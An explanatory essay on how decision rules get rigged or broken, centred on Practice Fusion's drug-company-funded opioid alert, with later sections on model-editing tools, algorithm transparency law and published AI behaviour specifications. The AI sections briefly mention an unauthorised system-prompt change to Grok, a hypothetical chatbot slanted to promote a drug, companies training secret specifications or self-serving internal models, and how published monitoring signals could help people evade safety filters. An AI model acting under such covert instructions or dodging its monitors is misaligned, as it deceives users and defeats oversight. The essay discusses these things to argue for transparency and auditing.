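By the end of November 2016, the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients to 97,000 healthcare providers. They fired about 230 million times in all before Practice Fusion removed them in spring 2019.

The U.S. Department of Justice claims in a heading that the program "resulted in" additional prescriptions, but it states only that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. It reports no figures and no adjustment for differences between the two groups. The alerts appeared for patients in pain, so a doctor who treats many such patients would have seen more alerts and would probably have prescribed more opioids anyway.

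Practice Fusion's own data have the same weakness. In December 2016 its staff told the drug company that doctors had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the launch. They also said that only 39% of patients on the extended-release drugs had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment they compared. But doctors may have given these drugs to the patients whose pain was hardest to treat.

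Li and Zhou make a better comparison, using Medicare prescribing records from 2013 to 2021. They compare doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion in 2011 with doctors who had joined the same federal incentive scheme but used other software. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as:

(change among Practice Fusion doctors) − (change among other doctors)

Any fixed difference between the groups, such as one group always having more patients in pain, cancels out. From 2016 to 2018, Practice Fusion doctors made 5.9% more claims for long-acting opioids than the comparison predicts. From 2019 to 2021, when the alerts were mostly or entirely gone, they made 11.6% more than it predicts.

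The effect grew gradually while the alerts were running and then levelled off, which is why its average was larger after they ended. Li and Zhou think that the doctors had formed a habit. Two findings count against the other obvious explanation, that patients who had become addicted kept returning for more. The number of patients receiving these drugs rose while the average supply per patient stayed the same, whereas returning patients would probably have meant that the extra prescriptions went mainly to existing patients. The effect was also about as large among doctors who had moved or changed employer and so had new patients.

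The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. There were no significant differences before 2015, which supports this assumption but cannot prove it. The study also classifies doctors by the software they chose in 2011, not by whether they saw an alert. Even so, it provides much stronger evidence of harm than the comparison in the court papers.

The paper also found that state limits on opioid supply and state databases for monitoring prescriptions did not meaningfully reduce the effect. In states where the public paid more attention to the case in 2020, however, the lasting effect was significantly smaller. Telling doctors about a rigged rule may therefore help even after its removal, though those states could differ in other ways that explain the result.

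Practice Fusion agreed to pay over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and about $118.6 million in civil settlements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The pain alert accounts for only part of this total, because the civil settlements also resolved claims that Practice Fusion had misrepresented what its software could do to get it certified, and that it had taken kickbacks for thirteen other alert arrangements with drug companies. Practice Fusion did not admit these additional claims, and no court has ruled on them.

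### Where each fact could be seen

Practice Fusion did not publish the rule behind the alerts. If it had, readers could have learned some of the facts of the case but not others:

| Where | What a person could see |
|---|---|
| On the doctor's screen | The prompts to score pain, use the questionnaire and make a plan; the menu with opioids among the options |
| In a published rule | The exact triggers, including the score of four; the lack of any condition about severe pain, earlier treatment or risk of addiction |
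| Only in emails and contracts | The payments; the marketers' edits; the sales forecast; the fact that the designers had read the CDC guideline |

A doctor who saw the screen during an appointment could tell that the menu included opioids, but she might reasonably have assumed that the software had checked whether they suited her patient. With the written rule, she could have seen that the software made no such check. A pain specialist could have compared the rule with the CDC guideline and found most of the departures listed in the first table.

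The specialist could have found a departure from the guidelines in the rule's text, but not the motive or the funding behind it. Publishing the contract would have helped, since it named the drug company as the source of the money. But the contract also included a promise to follow the guidelines, which might have reassured a trusting reader. The marketers' role and the sales target were in the emails, which outsiders could read only after a criminal investigation.

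Doctors could have learned most of what they needed to know from a short statement of who paid for the alert and who edited it. But Practice Fusion had strong reasons not to write one. As early as April 2014, an internal email warned that saying the drug company's money had influenced clinical decisions "has legal implications". Publication therefore protects against this kind of manipulation only if somebody can require a truthful account of who paid for a rule and who edited it, and can check that account.

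### How a rigged rule differs from a mistaken one

Without the emails, the pain alert could pass for a mistake, because a fraudulent rule can have the same wording as a mistaken one. A hurried but honest team might have copied a list of treatments from a respected journal, added opioids because doctors do prescribe them, and forgotten to limit who should get the extended-release kind. That omission would resemble the missing exception for eye drops in the cyclosporine alert.

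An honest mistake occurs where the author lacked knowledge or attention, but a manipulator can choose whom the rule affects. A fault is harder to notice when it affects only a small group. For example, the well-meant edit that Wang and colleagues made for pneumonia patients over 100 hardly changed overall accuracy, but it caused two extra errors among the 28 patients it affected, lowering accuracy for them by about 7 percentage points.

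Random testing can easily miss such a group. If a rule affects a share *s* of all cases, the chance that a random test of *n* cases includes none of them is:

(1 − *s*)ⁿ

If a rule affects one case in 500, a test of 500 cases has a 37% chance of including none of the affected cases. A test needs about 1,500 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and one strange decision may not attract attention. The same odds apply to honest mistakes. However, someone who knows which cases the testers will use can write a rule that avoids them, so the people who choose the test cases should be independent of those who write the rules.

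But a rigged rule can also be broad. The pain alert reached millions of patients and lasted almost three years. It was well disguised because each step looked sensible. Doctors should ask about pain, measure it and plan what to do about it, and with a menu they still make the choice. By contrast, the blank entries for sex and smoking status that stopped Boston's lead-testing alert would have puzzled anyone who read them. A manipulator expects other people to read the rule and can word it as good practice.

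The two kinds of author also have different incentives when their rules are criticized. Someone who learns that her alert fires for eye drops can easily fix it and may be grateful to the person who told her, but someone who profits from a fault has a reason to defend it. At the meeting in December 2016, a lawyer for the drug company expressed reservations about the pain alert because it had not had a proper legal review, and considered pausing it. The program continued. When the drug company asked for materials for the overdue review, Practice Fusion sent a set that did not explain the program's commercial purpose, so the reviewers would have needed another source to learn the most important fact about the program.

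Another possible sign is a series of faults that all favour the same party. If honest mistakes are independent and equally likely to help or harm a sponsor, the chance that *k* of them all help is 1/2ᵏ, or about 3% for five. Real mistakes are seldom independent, though, because an expert who sincerely believes in a treatment may make several in its favour without being paid. A rigged rule can also contain a fault that doesn't help the sponsor, as in the quality measure example. A one-sided pattern is a good reason to ask about funding, but it doesn't prove that anyone acted dishonestly.

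The US Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully take payment for recommending a product that a federal health programme may pay for, so prosecutors didn't have to infer bad faith from the wording of the rule. Practice Fusion's offence was to seek and accept money for an alert designed to increase sales. The alert's departures from medical guidance helped to show what the money was for, but a kickback for a medically sound recommendation can also be illegal. It makes sense to base the offence on the payment, because there is a record of it even when experts disagree about whether a menu is good medicine.

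### Warnings from the builders of editing tools

Creating Practice Fusion's alert took two companies, a contract and many months of meetings, but some rules can be changed by one person. In 2025, for example, xAI blamed some of its chatbot Grok's answers on an unauthorised change to a system prompt. Researchers who build tools for editing learned models have seen a similar danger in their own work.

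Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) built a tool for redrawing a model's curves. In *GAM Changer*, an early paper on the tool, they warned that users could inject harmful bias or maliciously manipulate predictions, and called for research into how to audit and regulate model editing. In a fuller paper a year later, they repeated both points and added that people who edit models urgently need guidelines.

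A second warning came from research on image recognition. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) developed a way to change how a trained model treats a concept wherever it appears. In one test, they altered a single picture to show a snowy road, then adjusted one layer of the model so that it would process snowy road like ordinary road. The model got better at recognising several kinds of vehicle in snow, including kinds that the picture didn't show.

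The edit did little damage elsewhere. Of 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, the model got only three more wrong than before. This precision makes the method useful for repairs, but it could also help a bad edit go unnoticed. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledged that direct control over a model's rules could make it easier for adversaries to introduce vulnerabilities, for instance by changing how the model behaves for a particular demographic group. They did not propose a safeguard when they discussed this risk.

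GAM Changer does have safeguards. After each edit, the software recalculates the model's accuracy for all the sample cases, for those in the edited range or for a chosen group, such as women. It also shows which other characteristics the affected people tend to share. For the patients over 100, it showed that the edit mostly affected women. Users can undo any change, and they must review and confirm all their edits before saving the model.

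These features should prevent many accidents, since they show a careful editor the side effects of each edit she makes. They protect much less against a dishonest editor, because she sees the warnings, confirms her own edits and writes the notes explaining them. The safeguards would be more useful if a second person had to approve the saved history and could choose which groups to check. Wang and colleagues tested whether seven data scientists found the tool usable and useful, but not whether a reviewer could catch a rigged edit.

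Alkan and colleagues, whose FROTE method changes a model through its training data, also acknowledged that a builder could introduce bias, intentionally or not. As safeguards, they suggested that the builder store the original data, the expert's rules and the new data, so that an auditor could trace how the model changed, and that analysts compare the model before and after the edit. They also suggested that stakeholders review the rules together, which they thought would be easier than getting many people to label data consistently.

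Comparing the two models seems the most robust of these ideas because it doesn't depend on the editor's stated reasons. If approvals for one group drop sharply after an edit, the comparison can show it even if the editor logged the change as routine maintenance. But the analyst needs a genuine copy of the old model and has to think to check that group. Peer review of the rules depends more on who the reviewers are, since a panel from the drug company's marketing department would have approved the pain alert.

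The Practice Fusion settlement, which came before all three tools, dealt more directly with where alerts come from. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company had to hire an independent oversight organisation to review and approve any sponsored alert before it goes live. The company also had to post documents about its unlawful conduct on a public website and report any evidence of kickbacks at other sellers of patient-record software. The review requirement addresses the right problem, but it binds only one company and works only if the overseers can find out which alerts have a sponsor.

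## The case for publishing the rules

The Practice Fusion settlement relies on one overseer to check sponsored alerts. If the company published its alerts, anyone could check them. Advocates of publication expect it to protect people in four ways: detection, because outsiders know things the authors don't; deterrence, because authors who expect readers may behave better; contestation, because an affected person can show that a rule is wrong or that the software misapplied it; and correction, because public pressure can make a model's owner fix it. Each depends on different conditions, so publishing a rule can provide some of these protections without the others.

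### How publication could protect people

The stop-smoking alert failed because its drug list came to include a nasal spray for dry eyes. The people who maintained the list had little reason to know about the spray, but an eye doctor might have recognised it at once. Publication gives such people a chance to look. If each reader has a chance *p* of spotting a fault, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* readers spots it is:

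1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each reader has a 1% chance of finding the fault, there is a 3% chance that at least one of three internal reviewers finds it, and a 95% chance that at least one of 300 outside readers does. These figures assume that readers are independent, but doctors who share an unspoken assumption, like the one about cyclosporine eye drops, will all miss the same exception. The owner must also publish the full drug list, not just the rule's wording, and 300 people must read it.

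Detection mainly helps correct honest mistakes. A pain specialist can also spot a rigged rule by comparing an alert with official guidance, but she won't learn who paid for the rule unless the specification records where the rule came from.

Deterrence works mainly on manipulators, because nobody decides to make an honest mistake. Suppose rigging a rule would earn its author $1 million, and exposure would cost her $20 million. If she cares only about money, she won't rig the rule once she thinks the chance of exposure is above 5%. Publication could raise that chance enough to stop her, even if no reader ever finds anything. But she has to believe that a competent person will read the rule, trace it to her and penalize her. Publication may also reduce honest mistakes, since an author who expects experts to read her work will probably check it more carefully.

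Contestation starts when one person challenges a decision. Suppose the law lets people with savings of up to £10,000 claim a benefit, but a programmer types £1,000, and the software refuses a woman who has £4,000. If the office has published its rule, she can compare it with the law and win her appeal. If the published limit is right but the software counted her mother's account as hers, she also needs to see the data it used. Either way, she has to know that software decided her claim, and somebody must have the power to overturn the decision. She also needs a standard to compare the rule with. If the law let the office set the limit, £1,000 may be harsh, but she can't show that it is a mistake.

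A person who contests a decision doesn't have to prove why the rule behind it is wrong, so contesting decisions works against manipulation as well as mistakes. But only people who notice a loss will complain. A patient whose thyroid alert never appeared has no decision to contest, and a patient who got an opioid because of the pain alert probably thought her doctor had chosen it.

An honest owner may correct a fault once someone points it out. An owner who profits from the fault needs a reason to give up the profit, and angry customers, voters or journalists may provide one. Public pressure is therefore most useful against manipulation, although owners will also resist hardest there. It depends on critics having some influence and the owner being able to make the change. Publicity might have made the patient group's early warning about the liver score harder to ignore, but later newspaper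 coverage didn't bring a quick change to the five-year cap.

### Rules with legal effect

Another argument for publication applies even to a rule with no faults. A line of code that decides whether a family gets housing support affects the family just as a regulation would. People can read the regulations that bind them, so on this view they should be able to read the code's rule too. They need it to plan, for instance when deciding whether to accept a few more hours of work, and to judge whether officials have carried out the law that the legislature passed.

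In *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things that French law regulates: whether an organisation may automate a decision, how the calculation may work, and what the organisation must tell people. They argue that the duty to inform determines whether the other rules have any effect. For example, the law forbids employers to select candidates by ethnic origin, with or without an algorithm. But a candidate who doesn't know that an algorithm rejected her can't challenge its use or its criteria.

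The idea is older than most of the software. Ducros and colleagues recount that France's original data protection law gave everyone the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing when its results were used against them. The right had almost fallen out of use by about 1990, and they place a major part of the blame on the data protection authority, the CNIL.

A rule in software is written down and applies to everyone in the same way, so it resembles a regulation more than the unwritten judgement officials have always relied on. The argument for publishing is weaker for a hospital alert that a doctor can ignore, or for a private lender's scorecard, which has no legal force even though a refusal may hurt the applicant just as much. It is also harder to apply to fraud checks, where people might use the published rules to avoid being caught.

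### France's duty to publish

France turned this argument into law on 7 October 2016, with its Law for a Digital Republic. A government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, links the law to a study by the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. The study had recommended that anyone who bases decisions on an algorithm should disclose the personal data it uses and its general reasoning. For individual decisions, the law gives public authorities three duties:

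1. Publish online the rules that define their main algorithms.
2. State in the decision that an algorithm contributed to it.
3. Give an affected person who asks the rules and the main features of how the authority applied them.

In France, the duty to publish covers only administrations with more than 50 full-time staff and local authorities with more than 3,500 inhabitants, according to the official guide, data.gouv.fr's *Les algorithmes publics*. The duties protect companies and associations as well as individuals. Under a separate provision, anyone can request source code as an administrative document, with exceptions for legally protected secrets. *France* (2026), a survey of French law, describes the result as a right to know when an administration uses an algorithm to make a decision about you.

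On paper, this is a good way to let people contest decisions. The model notice in data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite* tells the recipient of a decision that an algorithm was used in making it and what the algorithm is for, and links to the published rules. The government's original bill left out the notice. The Senate added it against the government's wishes, because people who don't know an algorithm was used won't ask for its rules.

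In practice, the duties have produced little information. In 2023 the research group behind the study by Ducros and colleagues picked 14 algorithms, from the one in a metro turnstile to one that estimates the risk of tax fraud, and used its legal rights to ask about them. It received only six substantive replies, five of them refusals. The exception was Pôle emploi, the national employment agency, which sent the source code it used to prioritise emails from jobseekers.

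The test covered both private and public bodies and relied on several laws, so it doesn't measure compliance with the 2016 duties alone. It also tested whether organisations would answer a request, not whether they had already put their rules online. Still, one success in 14 is poor. A public authority's silence for a month counts as a refusal under the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017).

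A person who gets no answer can complain to the CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, and then go to court. The researchers tried to study the commission's opinions on source code, but it couldn't release a full set because it lacked the staff and software to anonymise them. They found only two relevant court judgments on source code between June 2022 and August 2024. The duties to disclose an algorithm and supply its rules on request came up in 163 rulings over roughly the same period, so some people, or their lawyers, evidently do use these rights.

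More recently, Soizic Pénicaud gave a similar account under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on 17 March 2026. She cofounded the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, a volunteer group that tracks government algorithms. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026), she said that authorities publish very little about their systems and face no penalty for ignoring the law. Seventy volunteers had helped to compile the latest edition of the group's inventory of public algorithms, work that partly overlaps with what the law requires the authorities to do.

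At the same hearing, a member of parliament raised the case of Parcoursup, the platform that allocates places in higher education. He said that the CADA had favoured publishing the platform's algorithm, but that a court had sided with the administration, which had cited security flaws. Pénicaud replied that the British government prefers to fix such flaws rather than withhold the algorithm. This seems right for flaws that can be repaired, though somebody could exploit a flaw before programmers fix it.

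Pénicaud called transparency necessary but not sufficient for controlling these systems. French authorities have published too few rules to show whether publishing them protects people. The French experience does suggest that a legal duty to publish needs a penalty for breaking it and a watchdog with enough staff.

### Publishing how a language model should behave

A benefits office's savings limit fits on one line, but a language model's behaviour depends on training as well as written instructions, so advocates have had to decide what its developer should publish. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early proposal in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but agreed that the public knew too little about what AI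 companies were building to debate such laws properly.

They proposed that developers publish behaviour specifications setting out the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They gave three reasons:

- Users could tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour, and researchers could collect the unintended cases and study them.
- More people would notice problems, and developers would fix them sooner, much as publishing a program's code tends to make it more secure.
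- People have a democratic right to know which principles guide systems that are becoming part of their economy and government. Ball and Kokotajlo considered this the most important reason.

The comparison with open code is probably the weakest of these. A programmer who finds a bug in open code can often test and repair it herself, but a reader who finds a bad principle in a specification can only ask the developer to change it. The democratic argument doesn't depend on readers finding problems. It starts from the idea that people should be able to read the rules that bind them, and extends it to private companies whose models may come to influence many decisions.

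*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives some similar reasons for publishing OpenAI's specification. It says that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature" and gives critics something stable to refer to. It also compares the document to a written constitution, because people who change published rules have to do so openly. Anyone can also test a model against a public list of expected behaviours.

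OpenAI reports that it has made many changes to its Model Spec since the first version in 2024 in response to public feedback. This is some evidence, though self-reported, that publication can lead to correction. Outsiders can also hold the company to promises in the document, such as its commitment never to use system messages in its own products, including ChatGPT, to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. If an employee leaked a system message that did this, journalists could quote the promise next to it.

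OpenAI is fairly open about the Model Spec's limits. It describes behaviour the company wants now or expects to achieve within about three months, and OpenAI's current models don't fully comply. It leaves out some internal policy distinctions and much of the surrounding product, such as memory and monitoring. A user who sees a model break the specification can therefore show that the behaviour is unintended, but can't be sure anyone will fix it soon.

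### Public system prompts and their limits

A specification takes weeks or months of training to shape a model, but a new system prompt works at once. In *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay responding to the Grok incident of 2025, Scott Alexander argues that this makes the prompt the obvious place to look for hasty manipulation. The essay comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo directs. If a company publishes its prompt, an employee or an impulsive chief executive can't slip in a political instruction without everybody seeing it. The essay also imagines a chatbot that responds to a sad user by suggesting a particular company's antidepressant, which would be much like Practice Fusion's alert.

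This is mostly an argument about deterrence. A company that expects the public to read its instructions will rarely include an objectionable one, so the published document will probably look harmless whether or not the company is honest. The essay describes the specifications published by OpenAI and Anthropic as "pretty boring" and calls that the best possible outcome. It may be, but a boring document is weak evidence of a company's honesty, because the company could have left out anything objectionable.

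Alexander concedes much of this in the AI Futures Project essay. A public prompt stops only the crudest abuses, because a patient company could train a political slant into the model instead. He therefore wants developers to publish their specifications too. A company could still publish one specification and train its model on another. Alexander answers that companies also have incentives to lie about car emissions and the calories in cookies, but mostly don't, because regulators, investors and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. He would add legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers, so that an engineer who knew about a secret specification would have good reasons to report it.

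So publication could help even if nobody finds anything objectionable in the document. A company with a secret agenda can say nothing if it has no public specification, but once it has published one, it has to lie, and the lie might amount to securities fraud. This only works if an insider can prove that the company uses a different version from the one it published. The public version must also be specific enough to contradict, and a promise to be helpful and fair rules out very little.

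Alexander also accepts that some passages should stay secret. If a specification listed the most dangerous bomb-making techniques so that the model could avoid them, publishing the list would be foolish. He would let the company black out that section, explain why, and name outside experts who had read it and found nothing else in it. The public would then rely on confidential review for those passages.

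He thinks any government with a large enough market could require all this, since a company that had to publish its prompt in one country would in effect be publishing it everywhere.

Developers also use models that the public never sees. A company might offer a well-behaved chatbot to its customers while a more powerful model helps with its research, security and lobbying. If the internal model had instructions to put the company's interests first, the chatbot's specification would not reveal them. Some advocates therefore want developers to publish the specifications of internal models too, and to commit to doing so in future. Otherwise, a company could publish everything this year and keep parts secret next year without breaking its word.

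The case for including internal models seems strong, since they may influence what the company does more than its public products do. But publishing their specifications would protect people less, because only employees could check an internal model's answers against its specification, whereas customers can do this for a public chatbot. Enforcement would therefore depend heavily on whistleblowers, whom Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted to protect.

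### What the US government asks vendors to disclose

American procurement rules are narrower and have the vendor inform the government agency that buys the model. They grew out of President Trump's July 2025 executive order against what he called "woke AI". The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a language model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about such judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents (Federal Register, 2025). A vendor can therefore keep a slanted instruction if it discloses it.

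The White House budget office turned the order into guidance that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies what they must request from vendors and what else they might want:

| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| The acceptable use policy | System prompts, especially on how to handle incomplete or contradictory information |
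| Model, system or data cards, which summarise training, risks and test scores | The kinds of output that filters block |
| Guides for users | Results and methods of bias tests |
| A way for users to report outputs that break the principles | Changes made by resellers, or to comply with the rules of any other government |

The system prompt is on the optional list, though someone manipulating a model in a hurry would probably start there. Vought also advises agencies not to demand model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, when they can avoid it. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

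These disclosures can help an agency detect a bad instruction, and a vendor that expects an expert buyer to read its prompt may be more careful about what it writes. They are much less help to a claimant whose case the agency handles with the model, because the guidance doesn't require anyone to show her the documents.

Separate draft rules of June 2026 from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, would have banned contractors from deliberately embedding partisan judgements through training data, system prompts or other settings. But contractors would not have had to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*.

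The final clause, issued on 28 September 2026 and effective 19 October, is milder. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it replaces the neutrality requirements with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model to meet a foreign government's request or requirements.

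The clause does keep a requirement that would have helped with several of Boston's broken alerts. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors must tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate. This is sensible, because a one-off disclosure goes out of date as soon as somebody edits the prompt. But the contractor has to notice that a change has made the model worse, and the hospital took years to notice that a change had broken its amiodarone alert.

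## The case for confidential review and for testing decisions instead

The GSA clause requires contractors to report harmful changes to the government, not to the public. Some critics of publication want a model's rules handled the same way, with qualified people examining them in confidence, because publishing them could help cheats, competitors and attackers while adding few competent readers. Other critics think reading the rules is a poor way to judge a model, whoever does it. They would test its decisions instead, because the same rule can be harmless in one model and harmful in another.

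### Reasons to keep rules from the public

The best-known objection to publishing the rules is that people can game them, changing what they report or do to satisfy a rule without meeting its purpose. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, gives the example of tax audits. A tax authority may look for details in a return that have often accompanied evasion. If evaders knew exactly which details, they could leave them out, and the details would stop predicting evasion. The authority would then probably waste more audits on honest people.

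Advocates of publication can answer that the danger of gaming depends on what the rule measures. A patient can't change her age to get a better score, and a borrower who pays off her debts because she has read the scorecard becomes a safer customer. Kroll and colleagues similarly note that people are more likely to game weak proxies that are easy to alter. An agency can also publish its rules and still check some people at random. If it audits 2% of the returns that no rule picks out, an evader who knows every rule still has a 2% chance of being audited. How often people exploit published rules is mostly an empirical question.

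If a lender published a scorecard that took years to develop, a rival could copy it in an afternoon. Attackers could also study published safeguards. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an essay for the research group GovAI, Chan warns that listing the signs that a language model's developer monitors could help people get round its safety filters. A full account of why one applicant scored below another might also reveal the other applicant's finances.

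But an owner rarely needs to hide everything. Much of a scorecard's commercial value probably lies in the weights learned from the lender's own data. A rule that forbids counting old age against an applicant is no secret, because the lender's rivals have to follow it too. Owners who want to hide a bad rule also have a reason to call it a trade secret.

Experts may also be reluctant to sign rules that strangers will contest. A surgeon might say in a meeting that some patients are too ill to benefit from a transplant, but refuse to sign a published cut-off that a dying patient's family will read. Or she might agree but write a vague rule. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar habit among legislators, who sometimes leave a law ambiguous because they can't agree on the details. If software then applies the law, a programmer with no knowledge of the policy may end up deciding those details.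 Chan sees a related risk that developers who feel pressure to show that their models comply with behaviour specifications will make the specifications vaguer or leave out whatever is hard to achieve.

Neither work measures how often this happens. A hospital could reduce the problem by taking public responsibility for a rule and giving the author's name only to a regulator. Some reluctance may be useful, because the fear of criticism that makes an honest surgeon hesitate is also supposed to stop a drug company's marketers from rigging an alert. It would be hard to remove that fear for the surgeon without weakening it for the marketers.

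Finally, a published document may reassure people even though nobody competent has read it. Most people can't read source code, and Kroll and colleagues point out that even experts often struggle to predict from code what a program will do. The code for a learned model may show only how the model was trained, not the rule it learned. Kroll and colleagues also mention the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers try to write code that looks innocent to other programmers but secretly does something malicious, such as miscounting votes.

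A few good readers can be more useful than a crowd. If a specialist with a week to spare has a 30% chance of finding a fault, she is slightly more likely to find it than thirty casual readers with a 1% chance each, who together have a 26% chance. She can also read documents that nobody would publish, such as patient records, contracts and internal emails. The evidence of motive in the Practice Fusion case was in internal emails.

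But the specialist depends on what the owner gives her. When the drug company's reviewers asked Practice Fusion for materials, they got a set that left out the alert's commercial purpose. A reviewer who has promised silence also can't warn patients if the owner ignores her. An owner can both hire the specialist and publish the rule. If they all work independently, the specialist and the thirty casual readers together have a 48% chance of finding the fault.

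### How to prove which secret rule was used

Kroll and colleagues list the drawbacks of publication, and they also argue that disclosing a program's source code is neither sufficient nor necessary to show that its decisions are fair.

Publishing a rule isn't sufficient, partly because a reader can't tell whether the published rule produced a particular decision. The United States runs an annual lottery for about 50,000 immigrant visas, and some applicants suspect that the government picks the winners. Publishing the software would not settle the matter, because the program appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who reran it would get different winners. An official could also have run it repeatedly until a favoured applicant won. Other models change after every decision, so a published copy is out of date before anyone can study it.

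Disclosure isn't necessary because an owner can prove some facts about a rule while keeping the rule secret. The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that nobody has to guard. Suppose a benefits office has a secret rule for choosing which claims to check for fraud:

1. The office writes the complete rule in a file, *r*, and picks a long random number, *k*, called the opening key.
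2. It puts both through a hash function, *H*, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. The result, *c* = *H*(*r*, *k*), is the commitment.
3. On 1 March the office publishes *c* in a newspaper and keeps *r* and *k* secret.
4. In June the software picks out a woman's claim. She suspects that an official rewrote the rule to target her, and she goes to court.
5. The court orders the office to hand over *r* and *k* in confidence, and calculates *H*(*r*, *k*) itself. If the answer matches the published *c*, the office had fixed this exact rule by 1 March.
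6. The court runs the rule on the woman's data. If the rule picks out her claim, the office's decision follows from it.

The office can't cheat at step 5 by writing a more lenient rule in June, because finding another rule and key that produce the same *c* would take an impossible amount of computing. Outsiders can't work backwards from *c* to the rule either, but this depends on the random key. If the rule were just a savings limit in whole pounds, up to £10,000, and the office had hashed it without a key, anyone could hash all 10,000 possible limits and see which one matched.

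Step 6 still relies on the office to supply the data it really used. Kroll and colleagues therefore have the owner make separate commitments to the rule, the person's data and the decision. The owner then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision, without revealing any of the three. The woman could check the proof without going to court. If everybody's proof refers to the same commitment to the rule, the public can see that the office used one rule for them all. A proof can also show that the rule has a certain property, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's sex had been different.

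For the visa lottery, the State Department would commit to its software and to the applications, then take a random starting number from a source it doesn't control, such as a public draw. Anyone could then verify the result without learning who had applied. The authors concede that it would be harder to prove that nobody had added fake applications. Owners also have to design their systems for such proofs from the start, and the proofs can be inefficient for some uses.

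A dishonest owner might seal nonsense in the envelope or destroy the key. The court would then know that the owner had misbehaved, but not what the rule was. It could presume that the rule was unfavorable to the owner, as American courts may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

The larger limit, which Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, is that a commitment can prove that a rule existed by a certain date and was used, but not that it is a good rule. For example, Practice Fusion could have committed to its pain alert in July 2016 and proved that all 230 million prompts followed the design. Commitments would have been more useful in Boston, where someone added two blank conditions to the lead-testing rule and the log didn't record the change. Routinely comparing the running rule with its last committed version would have revealed it.

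Advocates of publication can also object that somebody must eventually make the owner reveal the committed rule. That takes a lawsuit or an inspection, and a patient whose alert never appeared has no reason to seek either. They object only to relying on commitments alone, since an owner can easily publish a rule as well as commit to it.

### A trade secret and a €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, considered how much of a secret scoring method an affected person may see. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't be relied on to pay.

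CK asked how the agency had reached this result. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her, but the agency claimed the rest of the information was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had explained too little. The agency gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. Yet the information she did have, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

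CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the scores that the agency had produced with the same formula over the surrounding year. With these, she could have checked whether the agency's account was true.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice gave her a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency can't meet this duty just by sending her a formula or a description of every step, because neither is short and clear enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. An agency might say that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two more years.

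If a company thinks that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. A national law can't deny access as a rule to protect trade secrets, as Austria's did.

The judgment gives supporters of confidential review much of what they want, since a judge may read the formula without it being published. But the owner, who has the most to gain from secrecy, no longer makes the final decision about it. This seems sensible for settling one person's dispute but is less helpful for finding faults that affect everyone. An applicant who learns that a longer stay at her address would have helped still doesn't know whether length of stay predicts repayment, or who decided that it does. Getting even that explanation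 can take years, as the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK had first won in Austria.

### What developers must show the EU's authorities

The EU's AI Act has authorities examine some documents without waiting for a complaint. With some exceptions, developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, must write technical documentation and keep it up to date, according to the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. The documentation includes the main design choices, the assumptions behind them and what the developer designed the model to optimise. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can ask to see it but must keep it confidential. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

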